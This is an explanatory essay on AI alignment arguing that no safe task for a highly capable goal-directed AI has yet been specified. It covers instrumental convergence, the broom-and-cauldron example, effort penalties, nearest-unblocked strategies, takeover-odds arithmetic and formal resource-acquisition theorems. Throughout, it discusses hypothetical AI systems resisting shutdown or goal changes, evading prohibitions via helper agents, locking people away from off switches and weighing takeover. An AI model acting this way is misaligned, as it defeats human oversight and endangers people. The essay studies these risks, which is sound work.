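# Why no task has yet been found that is safe to give a highly capable, goal-directed AI

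## What the claim says, and what would refute it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. One of its older questions is what people could safely tell a very capable AI to do. A number of researchers, most at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, think nobody has yet described a useful task that such a system could pursue to the best of its ability without endangering people. The main reason they give is that almost any task goes better with more matter, energy and control, which people need too. The claim is about the current state of research, and a single sound example of such a task would refute it.

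The claim also assumes, perhaps falsely, that the AI pursues the task its developers chose, and concerns only whether that task would be safe. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, a later statement of the institute's position, the more basic difficulty is that developers have no reliable way to give a modern AI system a particular goal, so they are a long way from getting an AI to pursue a goal they chose and then regretting the choice.

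### Goals, tasks and expected utility

A goal-directed AI, or agent, is a system that chooses its actions by predicting how well they will bring about some outcome. The chess program Stockfish is a narrow example. It steers towards a won position whatever its opponent plays, and computes a new plan when a move blocks the old one. The definition doesn't require the system to have feelings or to be built in a particular way.

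Theorists usually describe an agent's goal by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose an office robot has to bring someone a coffee. Its utility function could give 1 to every outcome in which the coffee reaches the desk and 0 to all the others. Since the robot cannot be certain what its actions will lead to, it weighs each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

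EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. If the coffee machine down the hall works nine times in ten, going there scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the café across the road has coffee 97 times in a hundred, going there scores 0.97. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest score of this kind, so this robot crosses the road. The price of the coffee does not enter into it, and neither does a pedestrian whom the robot knocks over on the way, because the function has no term for them.

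In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) uses an argument from economics to explain why a capable AI would act as if it maximised some expected utility. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. According to a theorem he cites, any agent that does not act as if it maximised some expected utility is open to losses of this sort, and he expects a system that can inspect and rewrite itself to remove the flaw. In *The Superintelligent Will*, however, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that an agent loses little by keeping some of its inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. The maximiser is probably best read as an idealisation, which capable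 agents may approach more or less closely.

A task, or bounded goal, is a goal that an agent can fully meet with limited effort and resources, such as bringing one coffee. With an open-ended goal, such as earning a shop as much money as possible, the agent can always do better by using more of both. Harmless-sounding goals are often open-ended. Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot, whose utility function in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) rewards winning as many games as possible, so no number of wins completes the goal. The distinction is much harder to write into a machine than to state in English. An article in Skeptic magazine argues that capable AI systems are likely to come into conflict with people because it is technically difficult to specify any goal that is not open-ended.

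### Means that serve almost any end

A convergent instrumental goal is something, such as resources or survival, that is useful for achieving very many different goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008; first posted in 2007) opens with the question of what harm could come from a chess-playing robot. The robot acts on a utility function that favors winning games. It can't win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If someone rewrites its utility function, it will stop playing to win, so it has a reason to protect the function. It also has reasons to improve its algorithms and copy itself to other computers, since both would win more games. Space, time, free energy and matter help with nearly every goal, and an agent whose utility function gives no weight to other people has no reason of its own to avoid hurting them to get these resources. Omohundro called these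 tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His thesis is therefore about what happens by default, and it leaves room for a designer who knows what to counteract and how.

Bostrom turned the idea into what he named the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to. He added that an agent may not find more resources worth pursuing if it lacks easy ways to acquire or use them, or if it is surrounded by rivals of similar power. He wrote that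 "almost any" agent would pursue such goals in the sentence leading up to the thesis, but only "many" in the thesis itself. Philosophers including Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, have since tested how far the thesis holds.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Readers of this literature may conclude that no safe task has been found, that most tasks are unsafe, or that no safe task can exist. Different evidence would support or refute each claim.

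The most modest version of the claim is that nobody has yet shown that a safe task exists. Nate Soares defended it in a talk at Google while he was executive director of MIRI, which published the talk as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He said that however large a computer he was given, he could not make a smarter-than-human AI that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. He assumed a large computer to show that the obstacle was not a lack of computing power. Anyone with unlimited computing power could solve chess by searching the whole tree of moves, but Soares did not know what program to write for the strawberry task. Somebody could refute him by writing down a single specification that survives scrutiny.

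Soares made a concession in the same talk about a hypothetical box that accepts a description of any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's value extremely large. He granted that people know how to use such a box to prove theorems or mine bitcoin, but they do not know how to use it safely on modest goals in the physical world. In an old speculation by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, uses up the Earth to build computers. Both cases involve mathematics, but the box searches among mathematical objects and returns an answer, while Minsky's machine searches among actions in the world, including building computers. The claim is therefore about agents that choose actions in a world with people in it, and a safe mathematical search does not count against it.

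The claim that most tasks are unsafe is stronger, because it covers the whole range of possible goals. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wrote that most goals would put a superintelligent agent at odds with human interests, because nearly all goals are easier to achieve with resources that humanity is using. A single safe task would not refute this, and exceptions are easy to list. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two: using as few resources as possible, and being as unintelligent as possible. To refute the claim, an opponent would need to show that the pressure to gain resources and control is weak or rare across the range of goals.

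But developers do not choose tasks at random. Even if 999 tasks in a thousand were unsafe, a developer who could recognise the safe one could choose it, so the proportion matters only if safe tasks are hard to recognise. MIRI's more recent argument is about recognition. *The Problem* holds that any given goal is unlikely to be safe to give to a sufficiently powerful optimiser, because developers are not superhuman and cannot foresee the strategies it will come up with. This reasoning is too weak to support a claim about the proportion of tasks that are unsafe, but it gives developers good reason to distrust their own choice of task.

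None of these authors claims that no safe task can exist, which would be a claim about every possible design. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), who put the resource argument into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, say that their result does not imply that powerful AI is necessarily dangerous. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in, but still expects that safe designs are possible in principle and calls them a long-term hope. Some other writers on AI safety argue that advanced AI is inherently uncontrollable. If they are right, nobody could ever have good grounds for calling a task safe, which in practice is close to there being no safe task.

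### What a safe task would have to do

A counterexample to the modest claim has to be useful, which rules out trivial answers. MIRI's example of one is a superintelligent machine buried deep in the ground, with no network connection and no human contact. That machine would be harmless, but nobody would pay to build it. People can disagree about how useful a task must be, and a lower standard makes the problem look easier because it leaves more tasks to choose from. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* considers research projects that would occupy many people for years, and predicts that any agent capable of them will be hard to supervise and contain while keeping it useful.

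The task also has to stay safe as the agent becomes more capable. AI systems now write software and answer customers' letters every day, mostly without hurting anyone, but a goal that is safe to give a weak agent can be dangerous to give a more capable one. In Bostrom's example, an agent that calculates the decimals of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most decimals. If it later finds that it can get more by destroying humanity, it stops cooperating at once, though its goal is the same, and its earlier good behaviour would have given no warning.

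Finally, there must be reason to believe the task is safe before anyone runs the AI on it. Soares and Fallenstein ask for an exact account of the problem the system is meant to solve and of why this particular system should be expected to solve it. They do not accept extensive testing plus a feeling that the system will keep working. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution.

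A critic has most reason to resist this last condition. Testing and repair are enough for much ordinary engineering, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that the second of their two accounts must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist, so nobody could have met the condition in 2014, however good their idea. A defender can reply that a failure at this level may leave nobody to do the repairs. Still, a proposal that supplied only the exact account of the problem, and held up under attack, would provide most of what Soares said he lacked.

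Benson-Tilsen and Soares end their paper with a concrete version of the test. They ask whether people can build a very capable machine that works on its own towards a simple goal, such as curing cancer, and has no reason to accumulate resources or stop its operators from changing it. If not, they ask what people could build instead. They chose cancer because curing it is clearly good, but a machine might do so in terrible ways, such as kidnapping people as test subjects or covering the land with robotic laboratories at the biosphere's expense. Their condition is slightly stricter than safety requires, since a machine with some reason to order more laboratory supplies could still be harmless. Meeting it also wouldn't guarantee safety, because a machine with no reason to accumulate resources could release a cure that poisons people. As of 2016 they thought it "not yet at all clear" how to remove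 such incentives reliably.

### Task-based AI

One proposed answer is to change the kind of job the machine has. A task-based AI carries out a series of orders from people, each limited in scope and finished at some point. Bostrom calls such a machine a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. A genie told to find a drug for one kind of tumour would deliver the drug and wait for its next order, while a sovereign charged with human health would keep acting for as long as there were people.

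Proponents had several reasons to expect the genie to be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a job, provided it notices that an order is ambiguous. Its builders can limit its abilities to what its orders require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Each job is limited in space and time. The builders also have less to explain to it. Describing a cancer cure that does not kill the patients is hard, but it should be easier than describing everything people value.

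MIRI based some of its hopes on this. Its *Why AI Safety?* sketches a future in which researchers first solve a weak version of the alignment problem, for limited systems just capable enough to help prevent AI accidents and misuse, and then take their time over the full version. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, describes a related idea, in which many services, each focused on separate tasks, replace one general agent.

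Nobody in this group thought the genie would be an easy project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, advised people to think about sovereigns first and list everything that could go wrong, because anyone who starts with limited tasks may dismiss problems too early. A genie's users would also face a constant temptation to misuse it, since it carries out bad orders as readily as good ones. Its main advantage holds only if further effort cannot raise the agent's score once the job is done. An order that sounds limited to the person giving it can still fail this condition when the agent is an expected-utility maximiser.

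## Why a small task can call for unlimited effort

Filling a cauldron with water is about as limited as an order can get. Soares uses it in the Google talk that MIRI published, borrowing from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. Suppose Mickey had written the broom a program instead of casting a spell. He would start with a scoring function:

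U(broom) = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

The program then looks for an action with a high expected score, as the coffee-fetching robot did. Soares calls this search "sorta-argmax" because no real program has time to examine every action and find the true maximum. The score omits nearly everything Mickey cares about, and the search for a higher score has no natural end. Each of these faults makes the other worse. The omissions would do little damage if the broom stopped early, and the broom could keep going without doing any damage if the score omitted nothing.

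### What the score leaves out

Soares writes that Mickey's own function would include −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone dies, and a great deal more. If we ignore the humour term, we can compare two plans. In the first, the broom carries a few pails, with a 0.99 chance of a full cauldron and no chance of a flood. In the second, it keeps pouring, which raises the chance of a full cauldron to 0.9999 but floods the workshop half the time. The broom scores the plans at 0.99 and 0.9999 and picks the second. Mickey would score the second at 0.9999 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.0001.

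Soares quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on the general pattern. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can affect, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) derives a similar result from a model in which people care about several attributes of the world and a robot's score covers only some of them. Because what is feasible is limited, the robot can eventually raise the attributes in its score only by lowering the others. Under the paper's assumptions, people end up worse off without limit, whichever attributes the designer picked and whichever optimisation method the robot uses. This result doesn't explain why the broom keeps working, because it concerns a robot that can always raise its score a little further, while the broom's score cannot go above 1.

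Many people suggest giving the order in plain English instead of as a formula, since a capable AI would understand what Mickey meant. Soares replies that this confuses the broom's model of the world with its scoring function. The model may describe Mickey's wishes very well, and the broom will use that knowledge wherever it helps to fill the cauldron, but nothing carries it over into the scoring function. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that if an AI can't correctly understand an order not to disturb the world, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips" either. That seems fair as a point about language, but the order not to disturb the world covers much more and is harder to measure. A cheap sensor can count paperclips, whereas no instrument measures disturbance to the world.

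### The last thousandth

Because the score is either 1 or 0, the broom's expected utility is the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full. After the first few pails, that might be 0.999. The cauldron looks full, but the camera could be faulty, the broom's memory could be corrupt, there could be a slow leak, or "full" could turn out to mean slightly above the brim. If a second look, a spare pail or a guard at the door would raise the probability to 0.9999, it would add 0.0009 to the expected score. A person would go home at this point, but the broom ranks the plan with the guard above the plan without one, because the gain is positive and its utility function assigns no value to anything else it could do with its time.

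Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* explains this more exactly using Cromwell's rule, a maxim in statistics against giving probability 1 to any matter of fact. Arbital was an online encyclopedia, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI alignment. A broom that follows the rule may have an endless series of plans to choose from, each more laborious than the last and with a slightly higher expected score. If every step removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the gains in expected score are 0.0009, 0.00009, 0.000009 and so on. The broom may therefore work without limit for gains that total only 0.001.

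Such a series can exist, but not for every task. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives a condition under which an agent would use up all the energy in the universe: for every result it could expect, there is a better one that takes one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. But extra effort also carries risk. If another pail has a one in ten thousand chance of cracking the cauldron, adding it becomes a bad idea once the remaining doubt that the cauldron is full falls below one in ten thousand. The broom keeps going only while it can find precautions whose risk is smaller than the doubt they remove, and a more capable broom will find more of them.

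Rounding might stop the program too. If it stores probabilities to sixteen digits, it will eventually round its confidence up to 1, and adding more pails will no longer raise that number. A designer could hardly rely on this, since a program that stored the chance of failure instead could still distinguish 10⁻²⁰ from 10⁻²¹.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the value of spare resources as an inequality. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent, and let Π₂ contain all of those plans plus some new ones. Then

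best expected value in Π₂ ≥ best expected value in Π₁

provided that the old plans keep their value and stay available at no extra cost. A free warehouse full of pails cannot lower the best score the broom could get. It may not raise it either, because the two sides can be equal, and in practice resources bring costs and risks of their own.

The broom doesn't need to crave power to do any of this. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, objects that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Soares could agree with both points, because his broom has one goal, which Mickey gave it, and it takes more pails to achieve that goal.

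### Charging for effort

People don't behave like the broom. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of oxygen. A diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps a growing stock of oxygen canisters at home. (They still answer "Probably not" when asked whether an AI could be satisfied to the point of leaving people alone.) One more canister would presumably make its owner very slightly safer, but it would also use money and cupboard space that the owner has better uses for.

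The rule of maximising expected utility doesn't include this sort of accounting by itself, as *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) points out. A designer can add it by putting a price on effort:

Score(*a*) = P(full | *a*) − λ × C(*a*)

Here C(*a*) is the effort that action *a* takes, and λ is the penalty per unit of effort, in the same units as the value of a full cauldron. Suppose each further check carries a penalty of 0.00005. The first check gains 0.0009 and the second 0.00009, so both are worth making. The third would gain only 0.000009, less than its penalty, so the broom stops at a probability of 0.99999. Whatever the pattern of gains, the broom could not have justified more than twenty checks, because the remaining doubt was only 0.001. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*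 (2012) describes a similar curve for a decision-maker who searches at random until its resources run out, in which expected utility keeps rising with effort but each further unit of effort adds less.

So a broom that is penalized for effort does stop, and the claim that a small task calls for unlimited effort is false for any effort that the score counts. But C penalizes only what it measures. Suppose it measures the broom's own electricity use. Carrying pails takes fifty trips, while pulling a lever at the sluice would send the village stream through the workshop and fill the cauldron at once, using almost no electricity. The village would lose its water, but C doesn't count that loss. The penalty even makes the lever more attractive, because pulling it avoids the penalty for fifty trips.

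The broom can also save effort by getting something else to do the work. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI because that is easier than doing the job. The second machine may then use any amount of effort while the broom's own effort stays low. A designer could instead penalize energy used anywhere as a result of the broom's actions, or negentropy, the usable order that all physical work consumes. Those penalties would be much harder to avoid by using a helper. But some of the worst harms use hardly any energy, such as locking Mickey out of the room with the off switch.

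### Lists of forbidden actions

Mickey might instead forbid the broom to flood anything or touch the sluice. But an agent that loses its best plan moves to the next best, which is usually very similar, because whatever made the banned plan score well is usually true of plans like it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. A more capable version considers giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 from its score for doing that. It turns to cocaine, and once they have penalised every drug on the prohibited list, it starts planning research into a new one. They penalise it for forcing any psychoactive drug on anybody. It then plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to do so, and then to advertise the drug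 so that people take it willingly. The programmers patch each of these, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. Later it becomes capable enough to resist further edits, and finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates in huge quantities.

Larger penalties would not have helped, because each patch penalized only one method of reaching a result that the goal still rewarded. A deduction of 100 was enough to make the AI avoid heroin, and a deduction of a million would have had the same effect.

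Arbital lists the conditions this story depends on. The AI has to choose plans by their results. The domain has to offer too many options for anyone to check them all. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a programmer could forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square serves the same purpose. The programmers must also lack an exact definition of what they want. A chess program has a complete definition of winning, so it needs no list of bad moves. These conditions also arise among people, as when a government outlaws a profitable practice and businesses move to the closest one that is still legal.

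A broader rule leaves fewer gaps, but it's hard to apply. Soares considers Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm. A machine that followed it strictly would interfere everywhere to prevent the slightest risks. One that followed it loosely would need human judgement about when to apply it, which is what the programmers were trying to write down. Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead, so that the AI works only within kinds of plan that people have approved. This closes the gaps, but the AI then can't use a plan nobody thought of, and new plans are a large part of what people would want from it.

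The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed, in a comment on the article, that patching of this kind looks doomed, but he expected sensible developers not to build a maximiser with improvised penalties. In that case, the problem counts only against that bad design. The article's author suspected that advanced systems would end up searching internally for the best of a great many options, whatever their designers had intended. A comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post about the same problem, gives a more practical version of Christiano's reply. It argues that people who write crude patches for chatbots, such as a ban on a particular word, know the system well enough to tell when they should fix the model instead. That works as long as they see the bad behaviour before it does serious damage.

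### Bounded goals with unbounded parts

A system with a limited top-level goal can still contain parts with open-ended goals. The broom's program might include a part that manages memory, which its programmers told to use memory as efficiently as possible. That goal is open-ended, even though the broom's overall task is only to fill one cauldron. Soares warns that a safe top-level objective may not matter if developers can't track whether any subprocess is acting as a resourceful optimiser with an open-ended goal.

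How dangerous this is depends on what the part can do. A fixed compression routine will always compress files in the same way. But a memory manager that can also propose actions in the outside world could rent or steal time on other computers to search for a better compression method, and it would have a reason to continue after the cauldron was full. Arbital therefore requires every subprocess, and any machine the agent builds along the way, to have a bounded task as well. A programmer could check each part of a broom whose code was written by hand, but developers of today's AI systems train large neural networks that they can only partly interpret, so they have no complete list of parts to check. The evidence for this danger is thin, however. Arbital concedes that runaway internal optimisers would be hard to produce with the machine learning of its day, or to represent faithfully in a toy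 problem.

### Exactly one paperclip

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes the cauldron argument about an AI that has to produce one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12* summarises him as saying that the AI always does better by making more certain of its count than by stopping, and can end up putting most resources into infrastructure at people's expense. An AI asked for exactly one paperclip has much less to count, but it can still recheck its work and post guards.

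Critics accept that such an AI would have some use for more resources, but they deny that taking over the world would be a sensible way to make a paperclip when the AI already has a paperclip machine. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might gamble on a one-in-a-million chance of takeover, because winning could bring it, say, 10³⁰ paperclips, compared with a million from honest work. An AI that wants exactly one has much less reason to gamble, because it already has a 0.999 chance of getting it and could raise that chance by at most 0.001.

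Some arithmetic shows how far this reply reaches. Let *p* be the chance that ordinary work succeeds, *q* the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, and *f* the chance that the AI still ends up with its one paperclip if the attempt fails. Let *k* be any cost that the score charges for trying. If a successful takeover would make the paperclip certain, the attempt is worth making only when

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f* − *k* > *p*

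With *p* at 0.999 and nothing charged for the attempt, the AI needs these odds:

| Chance that the paperclip survives a failed takeover (*f*) | Takeover is worth trying if its chance of success (*q*) is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | 0 |

If the people who defeat the AI would also melt its paperclip, a takeover is worth the risk only when it is nearly certain to succeed, and the critics are right about any AI without those odds. But the AI could finish the paperclip before attempting a takeover, and a maximiser has every reason to do so. If it then expects people to leave the paperclip alone even if they defeat it, it has nothing to lose by trying, so even a weak AI would have a reason to try.

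A penalty for attempting a takeover helps the critics much more. The AI can gain at most 0.001, so a penalty *k* of 0.001 or more rules out takeover at every level of capability, even when success is certain. Critics therefore add conditions to the goal. The AI might have to make its paperclips within a year and on a small budget, and lose all credit if it causes a single death. Subjugating eight billion people is far harder if no one can die in the process. On this view, each condition raises how capable an AI must be before a takeover is worthwhile, and the first very capable AI systems will probably fall below that level.

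Their opponents doubt that conditions add up in this way. If an AI had a one-in-two chance of getting around each of ten conditions, its chance of getting around all ten would fall to about one in a thousand only if those chances were independent. But the same people wrote all ten, so one method that none of them imagined might defeat the whole list, leaving the chance near one in two. The rule about deaths also has the same flaw as the broom's task, because an AI can never be quite certain that it hasn't caused a death, so it has a reason to keep working to reduce that doubt too.

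Each argument holds for a different kind of agent. The critics' argument holds for an AI whose takeover attempt would probably fail and ruin the job, and for any AI whose score penalizes the attempt by more than the attempt could add. Soares's argument holds for an AI that can get resources easily, with little risk to the finished work, by means that its score doesn't count. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies similar reasoning to goals that developers never intended. It recommends that developers consider satisfying such goals when doing so takes few resources and nobody has caught the AI behaving dangerously, because refusing would needlessly turn the AI into an adversary.

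Making one paperclip is the easiest case for the critics, because ordinary work almost always succeeds and extra effort can add little. Suppose instead that the task is to cure a cancer, and the AI gives its ordinary research a 0.6 chance of success. More laboratories, computers and test subjects could then add up to 0.4 to its expected score, and a penalty of 0.001 would deter almost nothing. To rule out takeover at every level of capability, the penalty for it would have to be at least 0.4. Even then, the AI might not need to take over, since it could acquire what it wanted gradually and at much lower risk. Even proponents of added conditions grant that an AI that never attempts a takeover could still kill many people by accident.

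## Why a capable AI would take the resources people live on

An AI that wants more laboratories for its cancer research could build them where nobody lives, and there is plenty of such space in deserts and the rest of the Solar System. So even if nearly every task goes better with more resources, people wouldn't necessarily lose theirs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their mathematical model to determine when an agent that doesn't care what happens in part of the universe would leave that part alone. They say the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because its assumptions are explicit, so a critic can point to the one they reject.

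### A universe of regions

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. Time runs in steps, and at each step the agent chooses one action for every region. A region's next state depends only on its present state *s*ᵢ and on the action *a*ᵢ that the agent takes there:

next state of region *i* = Tᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ)

The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its action may use them up, return them or produce more. Any resources returned or produced go back into the stock, and the agent can assign them to any region at the next step. Resources are the only link between regions. They include energy, matter, machines and techniques. A spacecraft, for example, lets the agent act in regions it couldn't otherwise reach.

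The agent cares only about how things stand at the end, and its utility is a sum over regions:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent carries out whichever feasible plan ends with the highest total. Nothing in the model happens by chance, so the agent knows exactly how each plan will end.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state the region could be in. Mickey's broom is indifferent to almost the whole world, because its score depends only on one cauldron.

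### Cheap lunches

A cheap lunch is a way for an agent to extract resources from a region so that each step returns what it used and at least one step yields something new. The agent may need to commit resources at the start, whereas a free lunch requires none. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because panels take energy to make and later return it. Strictly, their definition excludes panels unless making them and recovering the energy both happen within a single time step, though this is probably easy to fix. A lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves idle.

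**Theorem 1.** Suppose an agent is indifferent to region *i* and has an optimal plan, and region *i* offers a cheap lunch compatible with that plan. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from region *i*. To prove this, we add the lunch to the original plan. The lunch uses only idle resources and returns them, so everything elsewhere goes on as before. Since the agent doesn't care what happens in region *i*, total utility is unchanged and the new plan is also optimal. The agent is therefore indifferent between taking the resources and leaving them.

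**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose some plan *b* for those other regions needs resources that a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* would supply, and

U(*b*) > *u*

Then every optimal plan of an indifferent agent takes something from region *i*, because a plan that takes nothing can't do better than *u*.

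**Theorem 3.** Now let the agent care about region *i*, and let Δ*u*ᵢ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states the region could be in. If

U(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ

then every optimal plan still takes something. The gain elsewhere would make up for turning region *i* from the best state into the worst.

The theorems conclude only that the agent takes something, which could be as little as one solar panel's worth of energy in an empty desert. None of them implies that it takes enough to hurt anyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares go further in their discussion, writing that an indifferent agent will strip a region whenever this yields net resources. Theorem 2 also requires that the resources raise the agent's utility. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the result, keeps a similar condition, that the resources must be useful enough to outweigh what extracting them uses up.

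### Seven bits

How much the agent takes depends on the details of the world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares analyze a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. Changing a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, with the 1s in each region weighted by how much it cares about that region.

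Suppose people live in a region of three bits, 1 0 1, to which the agent gives a weight of zero. The only other region has four zeros and a weight of one, and the agent starts with no energy. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of the four zeros as fuel to change the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns the human region instead, it gains three units of energy and changes three zeros, for a utility of 3. Since *u* is 2 and U(*b*) is 3, Theorem 2 implies that every optimal plan takes something from the people.

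In this case the agent takes most of what they have:

| Human bits burned | Highest utility the agent can reach |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |

Burning two human bits is enough if the agent also burns one of its own zeros. More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions start with at least as many zeros as the human region has bits, every optimal plan burns all the human bits or all but one.

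Giving the human region a high weight doesn't necessarily help. With a weight of 10, the agent burns one of its own zeros to change the middle bit, and people end up with 1 1 1, which is bad for them if they wanted to keep the middle 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that, for any positive weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 in the human region and burns the other zeros or turns them into 1s. They conclude that the agent never leaves the region alone, whatever its values are, but every agent in their toy world counts 1s. An agent with a bonus *c* for leaving the human region exactly as it was would get 2 + *c* for leaving it alone and 3 for burning its bits, so any bonus above 1 would protect people.

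### Putting a cap on the goal

A designer might also cap the goal so that only the first two 1s count. The agent can then score 2 without the human region, and burning that region can't raise its score. Theorem 2 doesn't apply because it requires the score with the region to be greater than the score without it, and both are 2. The agent therefore no longer has to take human bits.

Theorem 1 still applies, because burning a bit is a free lunch. A plan that makes two 1s at home and also burns the human region for no purpose has a utility of 2, as good as any other plan. The model doesn't specify which of several optimal plans the agent picks, so people's safety depends on how it breaks ties. Even a tiny bonus for leaving the region intact would make the agent choose a plan that does so.

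But the tie lasts only while the agent is certain of success, and the broom never was. Suppose each attempt to change a 0 succeeds nine times in ten, and the agent learns the results only at the end. (The theorems don't cover this case, because the model has no uncertainty.) With its own fuel, the agent can make two attempts, for an expected utility of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. With the human bits it can make three, so it has a spare if one fails, and its expected utility rises to 1.971.

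| Agent's goal and situation | Leaving the human region alone | Burning it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 1 counts | 2 | 3 |
| 1s count up to two | 2 | 2 |
| 1s count up to two, each change works nine times in ten | 1.8 | 1.971 |
| The same, with ten zeros in the other region instead of four | 1.99953 | 1.99994 |

In the last row, the agent has enough zeros of its own for five attempts, and the human bits would allow a sixth. The gain from burning them falls from 0.171 to about 0.0004. Plentiful resources elsewhere protect people from an agent with a capped goal, because they shrink the gain from taking more until a very small bonus or penalty outweighs it, but they don't give this protection when every 1 counts toward the goal.

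### What a square metre of land is worth

Whether an AI would gain more resources from the places where people live than it would use to take them is an empirical question. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer it with two figures: a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy.

The figures come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), a study of how fast self-replicating nanorobots could consume the biosphere. It assumes about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre of land and 10⁷ joules of recoverable energy per kilogram. For sunlight, it counts visible light on a cloudless day, which is at most about 10⁷ joules per square metre over eight hours. The plants on a piece of land therefore hold about as much energy as ten days of the light that falls on it. Because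 they can be burned only once and the light arrives every day, an agent with long-term plans would have more use for the land than for the plants, though people would lose their farms either way.

Freitas also estimated the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, which by the same reckoning would yield around 5 × 10²² joules. The Sun gives off that much in roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. An AI that could harvest the Sun's energy would gain almost nothing by burning the biosphere, but one still confined to Earth might gain a lot. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the AI would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and the planet's matter to build probes. Sparing the planet would delay it, and distant galaxies would keep receding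 out of reach in the meantime.

### The argument from abundance

An agent deciding whether to take Earth's resources has to compare what it could get from them with what it would expend to get them, and the resources in the asteroid belt don't change that comparison. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore disagree with the view, which they attribute to Frank Tipler, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone, though they accept that space may well be the better place for an AI's computers and solar panels. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares writes that an AI needn't choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because it can harvest both.

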